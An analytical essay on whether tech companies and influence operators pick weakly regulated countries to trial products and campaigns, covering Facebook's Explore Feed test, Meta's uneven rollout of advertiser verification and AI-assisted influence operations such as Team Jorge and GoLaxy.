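Facebook said it was running the Explore Feed test in response to users who wanted to see more from friends and family. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, reported that people surveyed were less satisfied with the posts they saw and that the second feed did not help them connect with friends. Mosseri also acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to find and that Facebook had explained it badly. He said the company was changing how it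 decided where to test new products, but he did not describe the old method or the new one.

The test clearly meets two of the four conditions. Facebook moved publishers out of the main feed in these countries before doing so anywhere else, and it collected results on purpose.

It is less clear whether the test influenced what Facebook did elsewhere. The two separate feeds never reached the rest of the world, but in January 2018, while the test was still running, Facebook announced a milder change with the same aim. Feeds everywhere would show more from friends and less from publishers, according to the Benton Institute's *In Some Countries, Facebook’s Fiddling Has Magnified Fake News*. Mosseri later called this a better answer to the same complaint from users. He wrote that Facebook would use feedback from the test to improve the feed for everyone, but didn't say whether it had influenced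 the January decision.

### Slovakia and the weak-oversight explanation

The remaining condition concerns why a country is chosen. Nieman Lab asked Facebook why it had picked these six countries, and Facebook replied without saying anything specific about them.

Talking Points Memo's *Facebook's Experiments Abroad* offers the most sinister explanation, claiming that Facebook tries new tools in countries with no privacy protections, or with states too weak to resist, before bringing them to the United States. It attributes this to "knowledgeable sources and Facebook insiders" and calls the practice "the model" rather than an occasional lapse. But it names none of these people, and the feed test is the only specific experiment by Facebook itself that it describes.

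Slovakia does not fit this explanation. It was in the European Union, with EU data protection law and a press free enough to expose the test, so a company looking for places where nobody would detect or resist an experiment had little reason to include it. Struhárik's complaint spread quickly to the American trade press, as Talking Points Memo notes, because American publishers feared they would be next.

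The governments of most small countries outside the rich world have limited means to supervise a foreign platform, so a company choosing six small markets for some other reason would probably still pick several with weak oversight. The choice of the other five countries, which arguably fit the weak-oversight explanation better, therefore does not by itself show that weak oversight was the reason.

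The law also gave Facebook little reason to prefer any of these countries. In 2017 a platform did not need a regulator's permission to rearrange its feed, even in the United States or Germany, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, came five years later. Oversight of feed design was weak almost everywhere, so Facebook could not have avoided much of it by going to Bolivia, but it could have avoided attention. Slovak newspapers were in crisis after losing three quarters of their interactions, and Facebook itself would have faced a crisis if American newspapers had lost as much.

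### Soft launches in small rich countries

Companies also test products in small markets where weak oversight cannot explain the choice. Facebook first tried Reactions, the row of emotions next to the "like" button, in Ireland and Spain in 2015. It later released them worldwide, and Mosseri cites them as a successful test. In autumn 2017, soon after the feed test began, Facebook chose Canada for the first trial of a tool that let anyone see all the advertisements a page was running. Instagram, which Facebook owned, began hiding public like counts in Canada in 2019 and then extended the trial to several other countries, including Ireland and New Zealand.

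Mobile game makers do the same. The Finnish studio Supercell released Clash Royale in Canada, New Zealand and a few other countries in January 2016, two months before its worldwide release. All of these countries had working courts and regulators. Such countries appeal to game studios because they have few players, but those players behave and spend much like players in larger rich markets, so a studio can fix faults before most customers see the game.

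Several ordinary reasons could therefore explain the choice of a country.

**Self-contained networks.** Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random sample of users and comparing them with everyone else. This works badly when users affect one another. If Facebook had moved publishers out of the feeds of 1% of Americans, each newspaper would have lost at most about 1% of its Facebook audience, too little for editors to notice. Facebook would not have learned whether publishers would start buying advertisements or leave. Testing a change on a whole country shows how publishers and readers react together, and it works best where most people's friends and news sources are in the same country.

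This is also why the feed test did so much damage. Testing on only part of a country's population, as In Vichet suggested, would have spared publishers most of their losses, but Facebook would have learned less about how they responded.

**Language.** A language spoken mainly in one country, such as Slovak or Khmer, helps keep a network self-contained. English lets a company release an American product in New Zealand and read users' complaints without translation. Language does not explain the choice of Bolivia and Guatemala well, because they share Spanish with many larger countries.

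A company that has to buy advertising to attract test users may choose a country where advertising costs less, because it can recruit more of them for the same money. This reason applies to a new app but does not explain Facebook's feed test, because Facebook already had the users.

If a change drives people away, the company loses less revenue in a country where advertisers pay little for each user. WP Tavern reported that Facebook's representatives had described a regional test in six smaller markets. Canada and Ireland are small too, but advertisers pay much more to reach people there than in Cambodia. A cautious manager might therefore test a new button in Canada and a drastic change to the feed in Cambodia without thinking about regulators.

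**Little press attention abroad.** The American press rarely follows events in Guatemala or Serbia. A company can consider this and still respect the local regulator. This reason overlaps with weak oversight more than the others do, but Slovakia had a strong press with a small foreign audience.

The New York Times suggested another reason, according to the Benton Institute's summary. The Times called countries like Bolivia ideal testing grounds because their online populations were growing and internet-savvy. This was the newspaper's judgement and does not show Facebook's reasoning.

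### How to tell the reasons apart

A single choice of country rarely shows which of these reasons mattered. A series of choices can, and there are three useful tests.

One way to tell why a company chose a country is to check whether its risky features cluster in weakly regulated places while its harmless ones do not. If the company tests everything in small markets, their size is enough to explain the choice. If it tests new buttons in Ireland but tests anything that could hurt people only in Cambodia, size does not explain the difference. An investigator has to judge the risk by what the company knew at the start, because otherwise any test that went wrong would count as risky.

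Facebook's choices are slight evidence that riskier tests cluster in weakly regulated countries. It tested fairly harmless features (Reactions, the advertisement viewer and hidden like counts) first in rich countries, and the drastic feed change mostly in poorer ones. But these are a few well-known examples from one company, and Facebook would probably have produced the same pattern if it were only limiting the revenue at risk. Tests in a country where income and oversight don't match, such as a rich country with a weak regulator, would best separate the two explanations.

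Another test is whether companies move trials when the law changes, as Facebook moved its user terms before the EU's data protection regulation took effect. This is the most convincing of the three tests because a new law doesn't change a country's language or advertising prices. However, investigators would need dated lists of trials, which companies seldom publish.

The last is whether a company withdraws a feature when a regulator acts. This is easy to observe, but it mainly shows where a feature can survive. A company may launch a product somewhere without considering the law and still remove it when a regulator threatens a fine.

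Only the clustering test can provide evidence about the six-country feed change, because no relevant law changed during those months and Facebook ended the change after surveys and public complaints, not a regulator's order.

### TikTok Lite's rewards

TikTok Lite is a smaller version of the video app TikTok, designed for slow connections and phones with little memory. Its reward scheme gave users points for activities such as watching videos and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for vouchers or gift cards. The scheme appeared in Japan and South Korea before it reached France and Spain in April 2024. These were the only EU countries where the app was available, and only adults could earn points, according to Fortune (2024).

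The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, feared that the rewards would be addictive. PocketGamer.biz, a mobile games trade site, reported that TikTok had not assessed such risks before launch, as the Act required. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it might suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. On 5 August the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the scheme legally binding (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). TikTok also promised not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal.

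TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards without conceding that it had broken the law, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*. The Commission had not shown that the rewards had made anyone addicted. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who announced the withdrawal, said only that they "could have had very addictive consequences".

TikTok's launch of the scheme in Japan and South Korea is poor evidence that it was looking for weak oversight, because both are rich countries with capable regulators. The case does resemble a testing-ground story in its first stages, since the company tried an addictive feature in Asia and then brought it to Europe. But TikTok did not avoid strict law there, as it launched the scheme in two of the EU's largest countries about two months after the Digital Services Act had taken full effect.

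The missing risk assessment suggests instead that TikTok may have misread the law or expected no one to enforce it. Expecting no enforcement would have been reasonable, since the Commission had not yet concluded a case under the Act, and this became the first. A company that expects no enforcement will treat a strictly regulated country much like a lax one until a regulator intervenes.

European oversight did not determine where TikTok launched the scheme, but it made a large difference to where the company withdrew it. TikTok stopped the scheme within two days in the EU, the only place where a regulator had threatened to act, and its commitments applied only there.

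### Safeguards that arrive where the law demands them

Companies also decide where to introduce protections, and there is direct evidence of the motive for one of these decisions. In late 2025, Reuters published a series of stories based on internal documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects several of them, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025) carried the story about how Meta deals with regulators.

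Advertiser verification means checking an advertiser's identity before accepting its advertisements. Without it, a person can usually start advertising on Facebook with an email address or phone number and an unverified name and birthdate, so a fraudster whom Meta bans can open another account. In a 2022 analysis, Meta's staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products.

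According to the documents, Meta could have introduced advertiser verification in less than six weeks in any country where it operates. Staff estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion on Meta's 2024 figures. The company instead chose a "reactive only" stance, under which it would resist verification rules and verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it.

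According to the documents, Meta executives gave the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a plan in October 2024 to concentrate action against scams on countries where they feared regulation soon. Another document, from November 2024, put revenue from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. The plan is much closer to proof of selection than anything in the Cambridge Analytica case. Managers were comparing countries by the likelihood of regulation, although they did so to decide where to protect people rather than where to test something on them.

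The threat of large fines changed Meta's behavior in Taiwan. In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for and got more time, but still did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they demanded verification of all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the country than to disobey. Meta then rushed to meet the deadlines.

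| Market | Legal pressure | What Meta did | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Verification law with heavy fines for each advertisement | Verified all advertisers | Scam advertisements down by up to 29% in Meta's tests; larger falls in the ministry's figures |
| Singapore | Verification mandate; stricter code from January 2027 | Verified advertisers | Scam advertisements down by up to 29% in Meta's tests |
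| Japan | Meta expected a verification rule, which never came | Removed scam advertisements that regulators were likely to find | Fewer scam advertisements in searches |
| Hong Kong | Regulators relaxed a planned rule | Signed a voluntary charter | None reported |
| India | Securities regulator's registration system | Verified advertisers of securities from June 2025 | None reported |
| Thailand | Local guidelines | Extended verification to advertisers it considered risky from October 2025 | None reported |
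| United States | Public pressure after foreign interference in the 2016 election | Verified political advertisers from 2018 | None reported |
| European Union | Preliminary finding in December 2026 that Meta broke the law | Rejected the finding | Case still open |

How much verification reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan is uncertain. Meta's tests found an immediate reduction of as much as 29% in Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry said that stricter regulation had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and those impersonating someone by 94% over a year. But the ministry counted only these two kinds of scam, and during that period Taiwan was also scanning Meta's advertisements with its own AI system and running a portal for citizens' reports. Meta's figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of verification alone.

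Singapore's experience also suggests that verification has limits. Facebook still accounted for about 18% of all scam cases there in 2025, according to *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026). The new code requires Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to check advertisers' identities against government records by 31 January 2027 and to block financial advertisers without a Singapore licence.

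### Where the blocked advertisements went

An advertiser on Facebook can target several countries in one campaign, and Meta's software divides the advertisements among them. If a fraudster targets Taiwan, India and Brazil, and Taiwan's rules block the campaign there, the software can show it more often in India and Brazil. Meta found in experiments that this was happening. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from the blocked advertisements was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too.

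So people in countries without verification rules received some of the scams blocked in Taiwan, in addition to lacking its protection. Staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless Meta enforced it globally. The published accounts do not say how much scams increased in any one country. Taiwan has only 23 million people, so the increase may have been small when spread across the world. It would grow as more countries adopted rules, because the blocked advertisements would go to fewer remaining countries.

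Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz encountered the same boundaries when he placed advertisements promising an implausible return of 10% a week. Meta's system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore. The advertisements ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 users saw them. He chose India and Brazil partly because Meta's tools suggested engagement would be cheaper there.

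In his test, people in the United States and Europe were exposed along with people in India and Brazil, because none of these places required Meta to verify every advertiser. This complicates the idea that harm moves from rich countries to poor ones.

China is a different case because the victims are in other countries. The Chinese government blocks Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to foreigners, and consultants hired by Meta found that the government generally ignored scams aimed abroad. In 2024 a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Enforcement had worked, but it did not last without a government in China that wanted it to continue. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg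 had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

### Lessons that Meta took from strict markets

Meta also learned about safeguards from these markets. Taiwan's strict law let it measure how full verification would affect its business, and in Japan it learned how to delay a safeguard.

Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were using, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Staff wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule that Meta had feared.

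Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" and used it in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Meta was trying to influence regulators, and the case meets the conditions of learning and transfer more clearly than any of Cambridge Analytica's campaigns. But Japan is a rich country, and Meta acted there because it feared regulation. Meta took what it learned from a market with stronger oversight to several others, including poorer ones, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

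The playbook advises starting with voluntary verification a year before a government is likely to act, requiring it of "new and risky" advertisers six months later, and seeking more time if the government still insists on a rule for all advertisers. Meta's announcement for Thailand, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025), applies to advertisers who "meet our risk criteria". This resembles the playbook's middle stage, but a company that honestly thought checking risky advertisers was the best use of its effort would do the same.

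### Meta's reply

Stone said that the documents gave a selective view, and he denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best with other measures. He argued that removing scams from the Ad Library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year, and that Meta had set targets to reduce scams in the countries where they were most common.

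This last point suggests another explanation for the pattern. Regulators tend to act where scams are common, so a company that focused on the worst-affected countries would often seem to be following the law. But this explanation doesn't fit Taiwan well. Scams there were already serious enough to prompt a new law in 2023, and Meta did not verify all advertisers until the fines threatened its profits. The fall in user reports is hard to interpret because Meta counts the reports itself, and people may stop reporting scams when Meta does not act on them. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an estimated 96% of valid user reports of fraudulent messages.

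Meta has since promised to verify more advertisers. Verified advertisers already brought in 70% of its ad revenue, and Meta (2026) aimed to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year. In the same announcement, Meta said that whether an advertiser has to verify depends partly on where it delivers its ads. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked why the target was not 100%, Meta answered that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

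In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect EU users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) names advertiser verification as one possible remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said that it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in a year, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. Based on 2025 figures, the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. That exceeds the $7 billion a year that Meta's staff had estimated it earned from high-risk scam advertisements, so Meta could have the same financial reason to comply across the EU as it had in Taiwan.

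Meta's voluntary target, to have verified advertisers account for 90% of its worldwide revenue, may do less for poorer countries. Meta says the other 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But many poorer countries contribute very little to worldwide revenue, so Meta could reach 90% while most advertisers in such a country remained unverified. Its announcement gives no figures by country that would show whether this is happening.

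## Influence operations and the difference between a customer and a test subject

In a covert political campaign, an operator runs fake accounts, often for a paying client, who is the customer. The people who see the posts are targets in any case, but they are test subjects only if the operator is using them partly to find out what would work on another audience.

One way to separate a trial from ordinary business is to ask whether the operator would still have run the campaign if it had never expected to work anywhere else. An operator that has mines to protect in a country, or a client trying to win an election there, cares about the result for its own sake. Its staff will learn something, as in any job, but that alone does not make the campaign a trial. Weak oversight may still help make the country a good market, because clients there run little risk of punishment.

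### Prigozhin's networks in Africa

Yevgeny Prigozhin was a Russian businessman who funded the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 election. In October 2019, Facebook removed three networks aimed at African countries and attributed them to companies tied to him. *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* (Grossman, Bush and DiResta, 2019) covers 73 Facebook pages and seven Instagram accounts aimed at people in Libya, Mozambique, Sudan, Madagascar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. The pages had published more than 48,800 posts and had about 1.7 million likes, though some people had probably liked several pages. Many pages posed as local news outlets, and the pages generally praised Russia's activities and supported politicians friendly to it.

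The researchers started with an internal document from the Wagner Group, a mercenary company tied to Prigozhin, in which the company reported creating 12 Facebook groups for Libya. They found a page quoted in the document, then ten more with similar creation dates, identical posts and managers mostly in Egypt. Facebook confirmed the match and gave them data on the networks it was already investigating in the other five countries.

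The New York Times' *Russia Tests New Disinformation Tactics in Africa to Expand Influence* presented the campaign as part of a change in Russian methods ahead of the 2020 American election. But Prigozhin also had interests in these countries themselves. He had mining rights in Sudan, where Wagner had been training soldiers since 2017. In Madagascar, a Russian company with ties to him had made a controversial deal with a state mining company. The Libyan pages promoted Khalifa Haftar, a military leader whom Wagner was reportedly helping to fight for Tripoli. Shelby Grossman said in an interview carried by StopFake that the activity was consistent with Russian commercial interests and, to some extent, with those of the Russian state.

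The content also makes a poor rehearsal for America. In the United States, the Internet Research Agency had created opposing groups and encouraged them to clash, while most of the African pages tried to unite people around Russia's allies. (The Congolese pages changed sides so often that the researchers could not tell what they were for.)

The newest feature was that local people produced posts and managed pages. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, called this a "franchise" model. He said it made the activity harder to detect and may have been a response to Facebook's decision to publish the locations of some page managers (The Moscow Times, 2019). If he was right, the operators were adapting to one company's policy rather than to any African country's law.

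There is some evidence that Russian operators reused the model. In March 2020, Facebook removed a network aimed mainly at Americans that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running for individuals in Russia. The Africans involved were workers rather than targets, so the operation does not show that anyone had tested the messages on Africans. Working through local people was not new either, since the Internet Research Agency had persuaded unwitting Americans to organise rallies in 2016. Grossman and colleagues claimed only that the African operation was "a hint as to what shapes these operations might take in the future".

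### Archimedes Group

In May 2019, Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events and linked some of the activity to the Archimedes Group, an Israeli political marketing company. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (Gleicher, 2019) reports that the network focused on Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia, with some activity in Latin America and Southeast Asia. About 2.8 million accounts followed its pages. The people behind it had spent around $812,000 on Facebook advertising since December 2012.

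The Daily Beast reported that Facebook said at the time the motive might be commercial, political or strategic. The Digital Forensic Research Lab found no shared ideology across at least 13 target countries and concluded that the company was working for profit (DFRLab's *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World*). Evidence of who benefited locally supports this conclusion. In Honduras, the pages backed the government and attacked the opposition. In Tunisia, one candidate stood out among those the pages served, according to Inkyfada's *Who Profits from the Tunisian Facebook Pages Linked to Israel?* (2019).

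During Nigeria's 2019 election, the network ran one page supporting the candidate Atiku Abubakar and another mocking him as Darth Vader. DFRLab thought the supportive page was probably there to identify his supporters so that the network could later show them hostile material, although the pair also looks like an experiment in comparing messages. Other pages were careless. One called "Proud to be from Niger" used a picture of a mosque in Morocco.

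The company probably reused staff and tools across countries. Facebook's software recommended a Mexican page and a Honduran page to people who visited a page about Mozambique, although the three pages had different subjects and the Mozambican one was in another language. But Facebook named only poorer countries. The work went on for more than six years, and nobody has found a campaign that it was a trial for.

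### Team Jorge

Between July and December 2022, three journalists posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. They met a group of Israeli consultants whose leader called himself Jorge. Reporters later identified him as Tal Hanan, a former member of Israel's special forces. He offered to break into opponents' private messages, spread false stories and run fake accounts for at least €6 million. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) and OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describe what the journalists saw and could confirm. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

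He claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful, and the group said two-thirds were in Africa. Nobody has verified these numbers, and the group had a reason to stress its African experience because it thought it was selling its services for a campaign in Africa.

The evidence about the fake accounts is better. To test the service, the journalists asked Hanan to spread a rumour that an emu famous on the internet had died. Starting from the accounts that spread it, they found more than 1,700 Twitter accounts connected to 21 campaigns. They also confirmed that Hanan had got into the messages of an adviser to William Ruto, who won Kenya's presidency weeks later. Hanan sent a message from the adviser's account but failed to delete the recipient's copy. OCCRP concluded that the group appeared to have meddled in the Kenyan election, but Andrzejewski found no definitive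 proof that it was behind attempts to manipulate the vote.

The group's reuse of fake accounts is well documented. It used them for whichever client came next, not first in weakly regulated countries and then in strict ones. It used some of the same accounts to attack a Hong Kong businessman in 2020 and a British health agency in autumn 2021. In 2020 it also used its accounts to defend a former Mexican official wanted for alleged torture.

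In a sales demonstration in late 2022, Hanan showed an AI tool that wrote ten tweets against Chad's government in twelve seconds. The subject was Chad because the supposed client was interested in Chad, so the demonstration is not evidence that the group was testing AI on Chadians.

Hanan's brother Zohar told the journalists that the group refused jobs in Israel, where its members lived, jobs in American party politics, and jobs against Vladimir Putin. This is unusually direct evidence of how the group chose its work, and it shows that the group avoided people who could make trouble for it. It is only partly evidence about weak oversight, because the group was willing to work in Britain and its fear of Putin had nothing to do with strict regulation. Its refusal to work in American party politics also counts against the usual claim that such tools later move to the United States.

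The group also had ties to Cambridge Analytica. Leaked emails show that Hanan offered his services to its parent company and that the two had worked together. They also show that its chief executive asked for the surname of "Jorge" in May 2015, which suggests another possible source for the stolen Nigerian data that former employees described.

### GoLaxy

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that monitors public opinion for the Chinese government and businesses. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be GoLaxy's internal documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles, and uses AI to run fake personas that adapt to the person they are talking to. GoLaxy denied the account, and parts of its website disappeared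 after the New York Times contacted it.

The documents mainly concern Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169*, GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. It later turned to Taiwan's 2024 election. The documents also contain profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and about 2,000 other public figures. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy appears to act in line with Beijing's security priorities, though no public evidence confirms that the government directly controls it.

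The documents describe AI personas that run on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that did not exist in 2020, so the Hong Kong campaign cannot have tested them. This weakens the case that China practised on Hong Kong, improved the same system in Taiwan and was preparing to use it on Americans. The American profiles are evidence of interest, and perhaps of planning, but Firstpost reported that nobody had yet observed a direct campaign against the United States.

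Experts also disagree about how far GoLaxy had progressed. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson said that AI propaganda had arrived, and Vanderbilt University (2025) described sophisticated campaigns that GoLaxy had apparently deployed in Hong Kong and Taiwan. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) is more cautious, reporting that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be in testing. Most Chinese systems of this kind still relied on human operators. Ohlberg's description is probably closer to the truth, because company documents tend to make a product sound finished.

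Hong Kong and Taiwan were not convenient places to test influence tools unobserved. Both are rich, and Taiwan has a free press and researchers who specialise in Chinese disinformation. Beijing governs Hong Kong and claims Taiwan, so it would have wanted to influence both whatever their regulators were like.

China is a better candidate for the testing ground. By 2009, GoLaxy was advertising a system to help officials and companies notice and manage public anger. In 2016 a central directive required government bodies at every level to respond quickly to such anger, and courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began buying these services. Ohlberg describes a large, competitive industry that has spent about 15 years building tools to monitor and steer Chinese opinion. Some of its companies now cover Western social media too, partly because even officials in small cities want to know when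 they are criticized abroad. The tools therefore appeared first in China, where the state was ordering the manipulation, and companies then extended them abroad.

Even so, these were Chinese companies whose main customer was the government, and they did not choose China for its weak oversight. The tools may also work less well abroad. The companies generally cannot combine fake comments with censorship there, as they can at home, and few of their staff speak foreign languages well. Generative AI helps with the language problem but not with the lack of censorship.

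### Ukraine and the Baltic states

Journalists have often called Ukraine a laboratory for Russian attacks, and the dates alone give that description some support. Hackers broke into the computers of Ukraine's election commission days before a presidential vote in May 2014. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later accused the same Russian military intelligence unit of attacking the power grid and of helping to publish emails stolen from Democrats in 2016. That is some evidence of transfer, since staff who had worked on Ukraine also worked on an American election.

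The comparison fails on how the target was chosen. Russia had annexed Crimea and was fighting in eastern Ukraine, and it would have attacked Ukraine even if Ukraine had had the best courts and regulators in Europe.

Estonia is a clearer example of this because it was well governed and had strong oversight. In 2007, when it was already a member of the European Union and NATO, attackers disabled the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries after its government moved a Soviet war memorial. Estonia blamed Russia. The Baltic states attract such operations because of their history, their Russian-speaking minorities and their border with Russia.

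Other countries can still treat an attack on a strategic target as a warning. American officials had good reason to study what happened in Ukraine, whether or not Russia meant it as a trial. But tighter regulation would not have sent the attackers elsewhere, as it might have sent a company looking for somewhere to test a product.

### Chatbots in covert campaigns

Since 2024, OpenAI has published regular reports on people who use ChatGPT for covert influence. The early cases do not show operations moving from poor countries to rich ones. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that STOIC, an Israeli commercial firm, had produced comments and articles for audiences in Canada, the United States and Israel before turning to India's election that month. Another operation, run from Russia, wrote comments for audiences in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States.

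Later reports include more campaigns in Africa and Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account, probably Russian, that wrote for Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The account also supplied African news sites with articles attacking the West, many under the name of a Norwegian-trained academic who does not seem to exist. A separate network in several countries, including a for-hire operator in Pakistan, defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Both campaigns got articles onto local news sites but achieved little on social media.

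The same report contains unusually clear evidence of influence work sold as a business. Someone working for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running social media accounts and a supposedly investigative website about Africa. The user also asked it to edit what looked like a proposal for an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. Rybar appears to have been looking for customers in Africa, and nothing in the report suggests that it was using African voters to practice for another audience.

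Over the same period, other operators were targeting rich countries. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it refused. Chinese officials seem to have gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to influence American arguments about AI.

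One of these American campaigns may have been linked to an earlier one about the Philippines. An X account that posted the American campaign's cartoon of Donald Trump had also shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that fake accounts had posted in the earlier operation. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection. Even if the same people ran both campaigns, sharing old images does not show that they had learned anything from Filipinos.

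Evidence about what makes AI-written posts succeed also weakens the case for trials abroad. A Rybar user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different accounts. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Audience size apparently mattered far more than wording. An operator can't transfer its audience in Ghana to Germany, so it would learn little from a successful campaign in Ghana about how to reach Germans.

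Reports by other companies and academics show a similar mixture of targets. In May 2025, Meta described networks aimed at Romania, at Azerbaijan and Turkey, and at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, though AI played only a small part in them. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of the influence-related use it had detected on its chatbot Gemini. In 2024, researchers at Clemson University found one network using AI to praise Rwanda's president and another using it to support Donald Trump and other Republicans. They reported the Rwandan network a few months before the other, but found both on X in the same election year.

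### AI in recent elections

Much of the known AI material in poorer countries' elections since 2024 came from local politicians, their supporters or companies working for them. In Indonesia, a senior member of the Golkar party posted a video in January 2024 in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, appeared to ask people to vote. Indian parties paid for imitations of politicians' voices that could address voters by name. Fake clips of two Bollywood actors criticising the prime minister, Narendra Modi, also spread before India's vote that spring. In Bangladesh, a fabricated video on election day in January 2024 showed a candidate withdrawing.

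OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. OpenAI connected it to a local marketing company, and many of the comments praised Marcos. Before Ghana's election in December 2024, the monitoring company NewsGuard found a network of 171 fake accounts on X that used AI to write posts supporting Mahamudu Bawumia, the ruling party's candidate, who lost.

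The people behind these efforts wanted to win a particular election in their own country. They may have been reckless with voters, and lax rules may have encouraged them, but their actions can be explained without assuming that a foreign company was testing anything.

Similar material appeared in rich countries at about the same time. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, the same month as the Indonesian and Bangladeshi videos, voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that told them not to vote in a primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant who arranged the calls $6 million. Strict oversight affected what happened after the technique was used but did not prevent its use.

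Accounts of American and European elections describe covert campaigns by foreign governments more often than accounts of elections elsewhere. The difference may be real, since Russia, China and Iran have strong reasons to care who governs in America and Europe. It may also exist because more people look for such campaigns there.

Meta said that during the major elections of 2024, AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated. These included elections in Bangladesh, India and Indonesia as well as the United States, Britain and the European Union. The figure suggests that AI content did not dominate election misinformation in either group of countries, but fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post, and they cover some languages much better than others.

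### Where investigators look

Nearly every case here came to light because of what particular investigators asked about or could see. The journalists who exposed Team Jorge had asked about an African election. GoLaxy's documents reached an American researcher, who became alarmed when he saw photographs of Americans in them. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, but the Chinese officials who targeted Japan also used models running on their own computers.

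A Russian campaign in 2026 shows that exposing an influence operation can depend on luck. Its operators set up a fake research centre, planted stories in the press and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Argentina, Bolivia and other Latin American countries. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), they hired local researchers who apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) explains that these reports allowed OpenAI to identify campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had written the reports themselves, Russia's part in these campaigns might still be unknown.

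The use of local staff resembles that of Prigozhin's networks in Africa. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) discusses a possible connection. Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over what remains of Prigozhin's organisation. If there is a connection, the method moved from Africa to Latin America rather than to a more strictly regulated market.

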